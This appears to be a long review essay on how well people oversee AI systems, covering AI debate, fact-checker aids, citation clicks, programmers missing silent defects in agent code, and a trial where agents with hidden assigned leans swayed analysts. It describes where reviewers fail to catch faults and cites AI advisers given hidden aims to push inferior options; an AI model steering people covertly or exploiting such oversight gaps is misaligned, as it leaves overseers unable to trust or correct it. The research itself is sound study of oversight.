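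Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their decisions well. The final test had only 47 questions. Selecting debaters for persuasiveness may also explain why debate worked here but not with Michael and colleagues' AI debaters. In a separate test, AI judges made more accurate decisions when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a single adviser was more persuasive.

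Without the quotations, a debater could have invented a different story and the judge would have had no way to find out. Khan and colleagues also cite two experiments from 2022 in which debates of only one or two turns did not help people answer difficult reading questions.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge the truth of claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they have strong views, unlike a story they have never read. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Judges gave an answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser over three rounds, and answered again. The AI systems had reference sources to cite.

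*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no document hidden from the judges, so their advantage came from what they knew and how well they could argue. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged a single debate or consultancy.

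| | Debaters and advisers | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People with the story | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI with the story | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI with the story | 78% (60% without help) | 88% (60% without help) |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI with reference sources | 60.0% (61.4% before) | 70.1% (63.2% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | AI without a hidden text | 48.8% (51.3% before) | 57.6% (41.3% before) |

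Debate helped judges much less when their difficulty went beyond not having a text. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges' accuracy rose by a statistically significant 16 points after a debate, but they had started well below the 50% expected from guessing. They ended only about 9 points above people with a single adviser. With around 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 14 points either way, so the study is weak evidence that debate is better than one adviser. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, on which accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, which gives no statistical support for an effect.

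Rahman and colleagues' study gives stronger evidence for debate, and its detailed results show why the single adviser failed. Before hearing from the adviser, judges were right about 61% of the time, both in cases where the adviser was right and in cases where it was wrong. After hearing from it, their accuracy rose to 84% when it was right and fell to 37% when it was wrong, changes of about the same size.

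Real AI systems are usually right more than half the time, so this comparison is unfair to the single adviser. If people had responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 72%, slightly higher than with debate. Debate would still catch more errors. Judges chose the true side in 70% of debates, so they would reject about 70% of an AI's wrong answers, compared with 37% when the AI argued alone. But they would also reject about 30% of its right answers, compared with 16%.

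This calculation assumes that judges don't know which side the AI favours. A reviewer usually does, because the agent has already submitted its work.

### When people know the AI's answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that an AI was right most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a GPT model that, when asked directly, answered three of the four correctly. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers.

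People answered correctly 55% of the time before consulting the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone would have scored 75%. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It did make people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although this analysis was exploratory and each person had only one such question.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered up to 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would help a non-expert, so the list may have taken up time people could have used better.

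Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They may have taken any confirmed detail as support for the whole answer, just as some reviewers of the browser agent treated screenshots as proof. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without AI was right 73% of the time, about the same as the others. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people with AI, and two did very badly. Because the group was so small and people weren't assigned to it at random, its results can't show whether the AI's answer held back people who were good at research.

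### Showing evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output helped people check sentences from Gemini's answers. They assigned online workers to ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. Everyone could do their own research, and most groups also saw a different combination of the fact-checker's work, such as its search results, quotations from websites, reasoning, verdict or confidence.

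The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. The fact-checker was right about 60% of the time, and people without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3% (p = .023). No other version produced a significant improvement, and this one would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons with the unassisted group.

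The quotations helped when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. This fits the cost-of-checking theory, since a quotation is quick to compare with a sentence, while a verdict lets people skip the comparison.

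One group saw a debate in which the fact-checker argued once for each verdict. The debate neither helped nor misled people. The two sides did not answer each other, and the text was twice as long as the next longest version, so people may have ignored it. This is a much weaker test of debate than Khan and colleagues' three rounds of selected arguments.

By a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the fact-checker's whole output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. A tool that helps new reviewers may therefore need to be changed or removed as they gain experience.

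Jain and colleagues also let the fact-checker decide alone when it was confident and used the majority verdict of human judges for the other sentences. This combination was right 89.3% of the time with unassisted people and 91.3% with people who saw quotations, versus 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. Some of the difference between the two groups may be due to practice, because many of the people who saw quotations had taken part in earlier rounds. In the later round, the same method reached 90.3% with practised people who saw no quotations.

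### From stories to agent traces

Hiding a story from the judge creates a clean gap in knowledge, but it differs from the gap between a reviewer and an agent. The reviewer can usually open the trace but lacks the time, and perhaps the expertise, to understand all of it. Judges who had the story could have answered most of the questions without a debate, whereas a reviewer with the full trace may still not know whether an experiment was sound. Debaters who know more statistics than the reviewer could also make a bad argument that the reviewer can't refute.

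Debates between people in Michael and colleagues' study revealed an average of 3.5% of a story of about 6,300 tokens. The same share of the 13-million-token run that Pilditch and colleagues examined would take about 23 hours to read. Debaters would have to be far more selective, and the judge would depend more on them to find the right passage.

The story questions also had two answers each, one of them marked as correct. An agent's work can have several faults, or be good enough for one purpose but not another. Debaters could argue about whether to accept it, but the judge would have to weigh the faults as well as decide which claims are true. Even among the story questions, debaters in Michael and colleagues' study considered about 10% completely ambiguous, and judges had to guess which answer the question's author had in mind.

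A study from outside AI review offers a closer comparison for a reviewer who is short of time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check whether debt-collection cases met legal requirements. Every student had access to the case files, which averaged about 55 pages. Students who also had an AI tool's recommendations, with links to the relevant passages, were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than students without the tool. The study scored their decisions on each requirement against labels from trained annotators, so the result is more relevant to a reviewer's job than a count of flaws. But it did not test the links without the recommendations, the version that worked best for Jain and colleagues.

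Verified quotations would be easy to add to a debate about an agent's trace, since software can check that a passage appears in the trace. But they would prove less than they do in a debate about a story, where the text determines what happened. If an agent commented that all tests passed, quoting the comment proves only that the agent wrote it. The judge would need to see the test output, and a useful opponent would point out if there was none.

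## What clicks and activity logs say about checking

A quotation or link can correct a reviewer's mistake only if the reviewer reads it. Software can easily log each time someone opens a link, runs a test or edits a file, even when no one knows which outputs are wrong. But people can click and type a lot without checking what matters.

### Programmers working with a faulty agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared programmers' activity with what they achieved. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some described long exchanges with an agent in which they approved its commands and reported problems but paid little attention to the content. They then ran a within-subjects experiment with 36 people who knew Python, of whom six called themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced.

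Each participant had a coding agent write six short functions, such as one that adds up members' bills. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. Before handing in a function, they had to run automatic checks on it, and it had to pass. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a *silent defect*, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants did the tasks in two rounds, each with one task of each kind, and saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second.

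Smart glasses tracked participants' gaze, a watch recorded heart and breathing data, and software logged keystrokes, cursor movements and every use of the tools. After each task, participants rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work and how confident they were in the result, both from 1 to 5. Dissanayake and colleagues used all this to separate three kinds of oversight:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked.
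- *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do to check, such as reading code or running extra tests.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The rate ranged from 1 in 12 on the hardest task to 9 in 12 on the billing task. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

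Confidence ratings were almost useless for spotting missed defects, since participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Their ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and left the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, participants gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough. The ratings were also informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend measurably longer or run measurably more tests than others.

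### Where the checking broke down

The logs show that participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. To find out what the checking achieved, the researchers classified participants' messages and tests by whether they could have exposed the defect.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, without looking for a particular fault | 23 |
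| Looked for a particular fault, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Counting any extra check in the log as oversight would give an oversight rate of 92%, more than twice the share of defects that participants fixed. Most failures came from general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In the billing task, even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have missed the problem, but a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it because the balance should have been zero.

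Participants did extra checking in 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, yet the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They had become better at choosing tests and interpreting the results, which the rate of checking does not measure. Practice and the feedback between rounds may both have helped. The feedback led one participant to suspect a trap in the questions.

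This classification is much more informative than a count, but it would be hard to reproduce at work. The researchers could tell relevant tests from irrelevant ones because they knew where each defect was. The classification also took judgement, and when a second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the data, the two agreed 75% of the time.

### Time, pauses, gaze and heart data

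Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so not all of the difference reflects longer checking. Time is also misleading when tasks differ. For example, the Billing task had the highest success rate of the six but the shortest average time, 6.1 minutes.

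Participants spent 62% of their time not typing in tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% in the others. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movements did not distinguish the two groups of tasks. Time spent not typing was one of 21 keyboard and cursor measures, but the difference was large and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 21 (p < .001 before correction). The most likely explanation is that people stop typing when they read code and think about it.

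Pauses may still be a poor measure of checking in an office. The participants were in a laboratory, wearing cameras, and had little else to do. One person interviewed for the first study said they scrolled through YouTube while their agent worked, which a keyboard log would also record as a pause.

Signals such as gaze can easily mislead. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect (147) than when they did not (167). But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and left the other, the rate was about seven points per minute higher in the task where they succeeded. The overall pattern probably came from differences between people, and an alarm based on it would have been more likely to flag the task where these 16 succeeded. The watch's heart and breathing measures did not reliably differ between correct and faulty code,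 or between success and failure. They mainly reflected people becoming calmer as the session went on.

### The effect of a visible failure

Some interviewees said that an obvious mistake made them start checking again. One had caught an AI citing an article that did not exist. The experiment gave some indication of how long this lasts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

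If the effect is real, a single good result ends the extra vigilance, and reviewers of an agent that usually works will hardly ever be vigilant. But the 11 tasks came from six people, and the task with the silent defect always came last in their rounds, when they may have been tired. Fixing three more of the 11 defects would have raised their success rate to 36%. The p-value was .046, just below the usual threshold of .05. Overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure in a round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive and propose larger studies that control when the warning comes.

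### Opening a source and using it

Clicks on sources look like a more direct sign of checking than keystrokes, because sources are provided so that people can check the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues recorded both these clicks and people's decisions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Their 308 online participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time.

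The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so participants in the study had a reason to look at the evidence.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Opened a source when Theta was right | Opened a source when Theta was wrong |
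|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | – | – |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | – | – |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.0% | 22.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources without explanations made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, which is what a review tool should do.

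Some of the wrong explanations also contradicted themselves. One answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers that contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

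Participants opened at least one source in 318 of the 1,232 cases where they could (25.8%). Of these participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 did so every time. People opened sources for 26.6% of Theta's right answers and 25.0% of its wrong ones, so their clicks did not indicate which answers were wrong.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Nearly two-thirds of those who opened a source still answered wrongly, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. If the people who clicked would otherwise have been right as often as those who didn't, clicking corrected about 20 of 616 wrong answers. The true number may be lower, because people who open sources are probably more careful or were already doubtful.

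People may also click more when they are being watched. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT, and they checked the sources on 30 of the 47 occasions when it provided any (64%). The two settings differed in other ways too, since the people on the calls could chat freely with ChatGPT and had often asked for the sources themselves. Even so, the click-through rate in a supervised session may be much higher than the rate when people work alone.

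### How often people open citations

The rates are lower still in everyday use. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. When a results page included an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, people clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

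The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links and only the next page a person visited. They also collected the search pages in April, when some of the summaries might have changed. Unlike reviewers, whose job is to find mistakes, people using a search engine often have little reason to check the source, for example when they look up a film's release date.

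But people don't click much more when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but students moved the cursor over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to compare the chatbots reliably, but the low rates across all nine are consistent with the larger studies.

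*Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), an interview study of 21 people who had tried AI search tools, suggests why people don't click on citations. Fourteen complained that verifying the answers was extra work, and one said of citations, "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it." Yet all 21 had noticed citations that did not support the sentence they were attached to, an error that people can find only by opening the source.

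Screen layout also affects how often people click on sources or move the cursor over them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people wrote a short essay with the help of a chatbot. One group saw no sources, and four groups saw the same details about each source in different layouts. People clicked on sources an average of 0.85 times when they had to expand a list to see the details, but only 0.32 times when a preview appeared under the cursor. They moved the cursor over sources about 27 times when the details were always visible below the answer and about four times with the expandable list, though a cursor will often cross a large panel by accident. Click-through rates from tools with different layouts are not comparable, because a preview can replace a click.

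### Trust and doubt behind a click

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found some support for the theory that people check what they distrust, which would make clicks a sign of doubt. Their 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five, which were either relevant or picked at random from other people's questions. Participants could check a citation by moving the cursor over its number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked than to the others.

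Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found the opposite in a much larger experiment. They showed 4,927 American adults search results on nine subjects, such as gun control and vaccines, and randomly varied how the results looked. Among people who saw AI-written answers, those with more trust in the answers clicked more but spent less time on the answers.

The two findings can both be right, since doubt and interest can each lead to a click. Both are correlations, so checking may have affected trust. In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants who found a web address unrelated to the question would have had good reason to lower their rating. A high click-through rate is therefore not a reliable sign of either trust or distrust.

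Li and Aral's randomised comparisons are stronger evidence. Reference links raised trust in the AI's answers, and broken or invented links raised it just as much as valid ones. Ding and colleagues also found that random citations increased trust, although less than relevant ones did. Links can therefore increase trust without giving people better evidence, so designers who add them to a tool need some assurance that people will open them.

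Reference links also led people to click more and spend longer on the results. Highlighting low-confidence passages in the AI's answer made people trust it less, click less and spend less time on it. A developer looking only at clicks would conclude that the highlighting had failed, but some people may have sensibly dismissed a doubtful answer instead of investigating it. Li and Aral did not measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate, so the experiment cannot show whether the highlighting helped.

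### What a click-through rate is good for

Clicks are worth recording because they are easy to collect, they come from real work, and people's own accounts of their checking are unreliable. A click shows that the reviewer reached the evidence, but a missing click is more useful because it usually shows that they did not, unless a preview had already displayed it.

When a fault is visible only in the linked evidence, the click-through rate on faulty outputs limits the share of faults that reviewers can find by reading that evidence. If they open it for 25% of faulty outputs, they can find at most 25% of the faults this way. If the rate is 1%, it is clear without an experiment that the evidence is barely improving decisions. A high rate does not guarantee better decisions, since some people opened accurate sources and still gave the wrong answer.

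Comparing clicks on right and wrong outputs can also show how to improve a tool. Reviewers who open evidence equally often for both, as Kim and colleagues' participants did, need better flags. Reviewers who open evidence mostly for wrong outputs but still accept those outputs may need links to the exact passage that matters. A click-through rate based on 20 faulty outputs has a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points, so this comparison needs many planted errors or a long record of mistakes found later.

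### Why it should not become a target

Clicks can help distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones only when people choose whether to make them. All of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had to run the automatic checks, so the log of those checks could not show who would find the defect. Passing the checks even reassured some participants, one of whom assumed that the code was correct because it had passed.

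In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) required 372 people to cite at least four sources in a short essay, again with four different layouts. The average was about 5.4 citations in every layout. But people with previews opened sources only 1.2 times on average and spent 23 seconds reading in total, while those who had to expand a list opened sources 4.5 times and spent 69 seconds. Counting citations would not have revealed this difference, and many people must have cited sources they had seen only as a snippet or a title.

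In the earlier experiment by He and Liu, people with the expandable list clicked more than two and a half times as often as people with previews. A team rewarded for clicks could easily get a similar increase by removing a useful preview or leaving the most important fact out of a summary.

A click-through target can also make checking worse among reviewers who take it seriously. Suppose a reviewer has 40 minutes for 40 outputs, and finding a fault in the evidence takes four minutes. Without a target, the reviewer can properly examine the ten most suspicious outputs, which gives a click-through rate of 25%. With a target of 100%, the reviewer opens the evidence for every output but has only one minute for each, and finds nothing. To reward careful reviewing, an organisation would do better to plant some errors and count how many each reviewer catches and how much good work each wrongly rejects.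 It would then use the click log only to find out why errors got through.

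## Experiments on judgement calls that have no correct answer

Counting how many planted errors reviewers catch works only for decisions that can be wrong. Many of an agent's decisions are judgement calls, where a competent person could defend either option. For example, an analyst studying whether a scheme helps farmers could reasonably measure productivity as harvest per hectare or harvest per dollar spent. If the agent picks one and the analyst agrees, researchers can't score the decision as right or wrong, so they can't calculate accuracy or overreliance.

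Counting how often people agree with the agent is not much better. Suppose 70 of 100 analysts would choose harvest per hectare without a recommendation. If the agent recommends it to all of them and 85 choose it, the agreement rate is 85%, but the agent has changed only about 15 decisions.

### Randomising what the agent favours

Researchers can measure the agent's influence by choosing at random, for each person, which option it will favour. They then compare the two groups:

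effect of the lean = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing option A when the agent favours B

Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the agent. If 85% choose harvest per hectare when the agent favours it and 55% choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the effect is 30 percentage points. In this example, 85% of the first group and 45% of the second followed the agent, an average of 65%. With groups of equal size, this average is always 50% plus half the effect, so an average of 50% means the agent had no effect.

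This method also takes care of coincidental agreement without asking people for a first answer, as Schemmer and colleagues had to.

### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, used random leans with 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistical study of cause and effect). Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its farms, and the analysts had to estimate the service's benefit and recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

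The work involved four analytical decisions and the recommendation itself, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with both options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels of productivity, with adjustments | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
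| Farms to assess | All members | Only farms in the programme |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

Such choices can reverse a recommendation. Suppose the service raises productivity by 5% on 80 small farms and has no effect on 20 large ones that grow three-quarters of the crop. The average gain is large enough for the board if every farm counts equally (4%), but not if farms are weighted by production (1.25%).

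For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the trial, explains that the agent received its side in hidden instructions. It had to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants knew or guessed that the agent had been assigned a side.

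| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | < .001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | .069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | .110 |
| Changing sides after taking a position | 53 points | < .001 |

On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, the 72-point effect means that about 72% of these decisions would have been reversed if the coin toss had made the agent favour the other side, and the other 28% would have stayed the same.

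In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side, and many participants probably had no opinion yet. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, which implies that they switched only about 7% of the time when it agreed. This comparison covers a minority of the decisions, but it is fair because the coin flip did not depend on which side the participant had taken. IT之家 reports that neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

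### How the earlier choices settled the recommendation

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect and was not statistically significant. With only one recommendation per person, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. There is also good reason to expect a smaller effect at that stage, because the analyst already had an estimate and the board had set a threshold, which left less room for judgement.

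But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the leans on the four analytical decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, so knowing the leans gave about ten more correct predictions among the 50 people. If the researchers had randomised only the agent's view of the final recommendation, they would have missed most of this influence.

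The third result in the table comes closest to measuring a mistake. Someone who estimates a gain well above the board's threshold and then recommends ending the service has contradicted their own analysis, whichever method they used. The agent's lean may have made such contradictions more common, but the evidence is weak. Checking a person's decisions for consistency is still a useful way to look for faults when no single decision has a correct answer.

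### How far to trust the 72 points

Cornelißen reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration gives less protection against choosing whichever reasonable analysis shows the largest effect, but an effect of 72 points would be hard to produce that way, so this matters little for the main result.

The effect may not be as large in ordinary work. The trial used a single case with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had worked as analysts for two years or less. People who know a cooperative well might have firm views on whether to count farms or tonnes. The agent was also told to argue for one side, and an ordinary agent might not argue so persistently. Ordinary agents do still favour some options, though. Without an assigned side, the agent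 chose the same five options in 91% of test runs.

Everyone in the trial worked with an AI agent, so the results cannot show whether a human colleague making the same arguments would have had as much influence. People also follow suggestions that don't come from AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but their valuations moved towards those prices as much as students' did. This is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal one sees.

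### What the analysts said afterwards

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner takes this as a sign that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence.

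The 15% is weaker evidence of unawareness than it may seem, because people asked to justify a choice normally give their reasons, not how they came across them. An analyst who writes that land is the cooperative's scarcest resource has given a proper reason for measuring yield per hectare, even if the agent suggested it first. Some participants may have known that they had followed the agent. The estate agents' answers are stronger evidence of unawareness, because they largely denied that the listing price had influenced them at all.

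It makes little difference to readers of the final report, though, whether the analyst was unaware or just didn't mention it. They see an expert's signature and a sensible justification, and can't tell that a different assigned lean would probably have led to the opposite choice, justified just as sensibly.

### Whether following the agent is a fault

Following advice is clearly a mistake when the adviser promotes a worse option and the person could have known it was worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 participants were given scenarios with one option designed to be the best and three inferior ones. Two AI advisers with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option increased people's preference for it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions.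 In those decisions, 86.8% of participants still called one of these advisers helpful and 78.9% the other, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

In Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment, none of the options was worse than the others. The agent made an honest case for a defensible choice, and someone with no opinion has a reason to accept a sound argument. Arguing further would have taken time without making the analysis more correct. The agent also seems to have been useful. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips determined only which choice the agent favoured, so they can't show how much of this improvement came from having an agent. But if the agent caused even part of the difference, an analyst who avoided it to protect their independence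 could easily end up with a worse analysis.

The strongest counterargument is that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the alternative. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about other options. A good argument for yield per hectare does not show that it is better than yield per dollar, because there is also a good argument for yield per dollar. The choice should depend on what the cooperative values, and a coin flip contains no information about that.

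Human analysts' preferences can be just as arbitrary. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) draws on a project in which many teams of researchers analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis found that the researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason their estimates differed, because researchers with different beliefs tended to choose different, defensible methods. When two AI coding agents were given the same prior belief in their instructions, their average estimates barely changed. An agent's preference may therefore replace a human bias rather than a neutral judgement.

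However, people's biases differ, while many people may use the same agent. Suppose ten teams face a choice on which experts are evenly divided. If they decide independently, all ten will make the same choice about once in 500 cases. If they all use an agent that favours the same option and each follows it 86% of the time, all ten will choose that option in about 22% of cases. Readers would reasonably take this agreement as strong evidence for the method, even though the teams have mostly repeated one agent's preference. When human teams disagree, readers can at least see that the result depends on a judgement call.

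Whether deference is harmful depends on why the person's judgement was needed. An employer who wants a competent analysis quickly may not mind which defensible method the analyst uses. But an organisation that asks several analysts for independent opinions, or relies on a person to check an AI system's preferences, loses the independent judgement it needs if those people defer to the AI.

Researchers can also compare advice with each person's own values instead of a common answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* describes an online study in which participants saw three AI advisers respond to eight everyday dilemmas. The researchers built all three advisers from the participant's value profile. One matched both the decision those values supported and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants chose which adviser they would prefer to ask.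 For new tasks, they also chose which one they would consult, let draft a message or let act for them. This method can show that advice suits one person and not another, though its results are only as accurate as the value profiles.

### Showing people the choices an agent made

If people defer partly because they never see the alternatives, a review tool could show those alternatives. Two studies from 2026 tried this, but only one measured whether people gave the agent's result less weight.

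That study appears in *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the browser-agent studies. The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each considered two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. They marked their best guess and its uncertainty on a scale, looked at what the researchers called AI-generated results, and marked their answer again.

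For one question, participants saw a single analysis, which the researchers had chosen because its result was the lowest or highest of nine defensible ones. For the other, they saw either three analyses (the lowest, middle and highest) or all nine, in a grid showing which choices had led to which result. The main measure was the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (displayed result − first answer)

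Someone who ignores the result scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. When participants saw several results, the researchers used the extreme one that the person had moved towards.

| | Difference when people saw several analyses | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result (0 to 1) | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 s | 103 to 173 s |
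| Mental load from the task's complexity (1 to 9) | +0.67 | 0.24 to 1.09 |
| Mental load from the presentation (1 to 9) | +0.41 | 0.01 to 0.80 |

If an extreme result was ten points from a person's first answer, they moved about 2.8 points less towards it on average when they could see the alternatives, a reduction of 0.63 standard deviations. A few participants gave very strange answers, so the researchers had to depart from their preregistered plan and remove some implausible values.

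Some of this reduction follows from the design, because people who see three results can aim for the middle, while those who see only one have nothing else to move towards. The usual benefit would probably be smaller, since real agents won't always produce the most extreme defensible result. It is more telling that people did not come up with the missing alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six suggested a specific change to the model or its variables.

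The display also had little effect on people's uncertainty. The defensible results for both questions ranged from negative to positive, which should have made people less sure of the answer, yet the range of values they considered plausible was hardly wider than when they had seen one analysis. They moved towards the middle result without taking in how much the results disagreed. Showing nine analyses instead of three had no clear further benefit.

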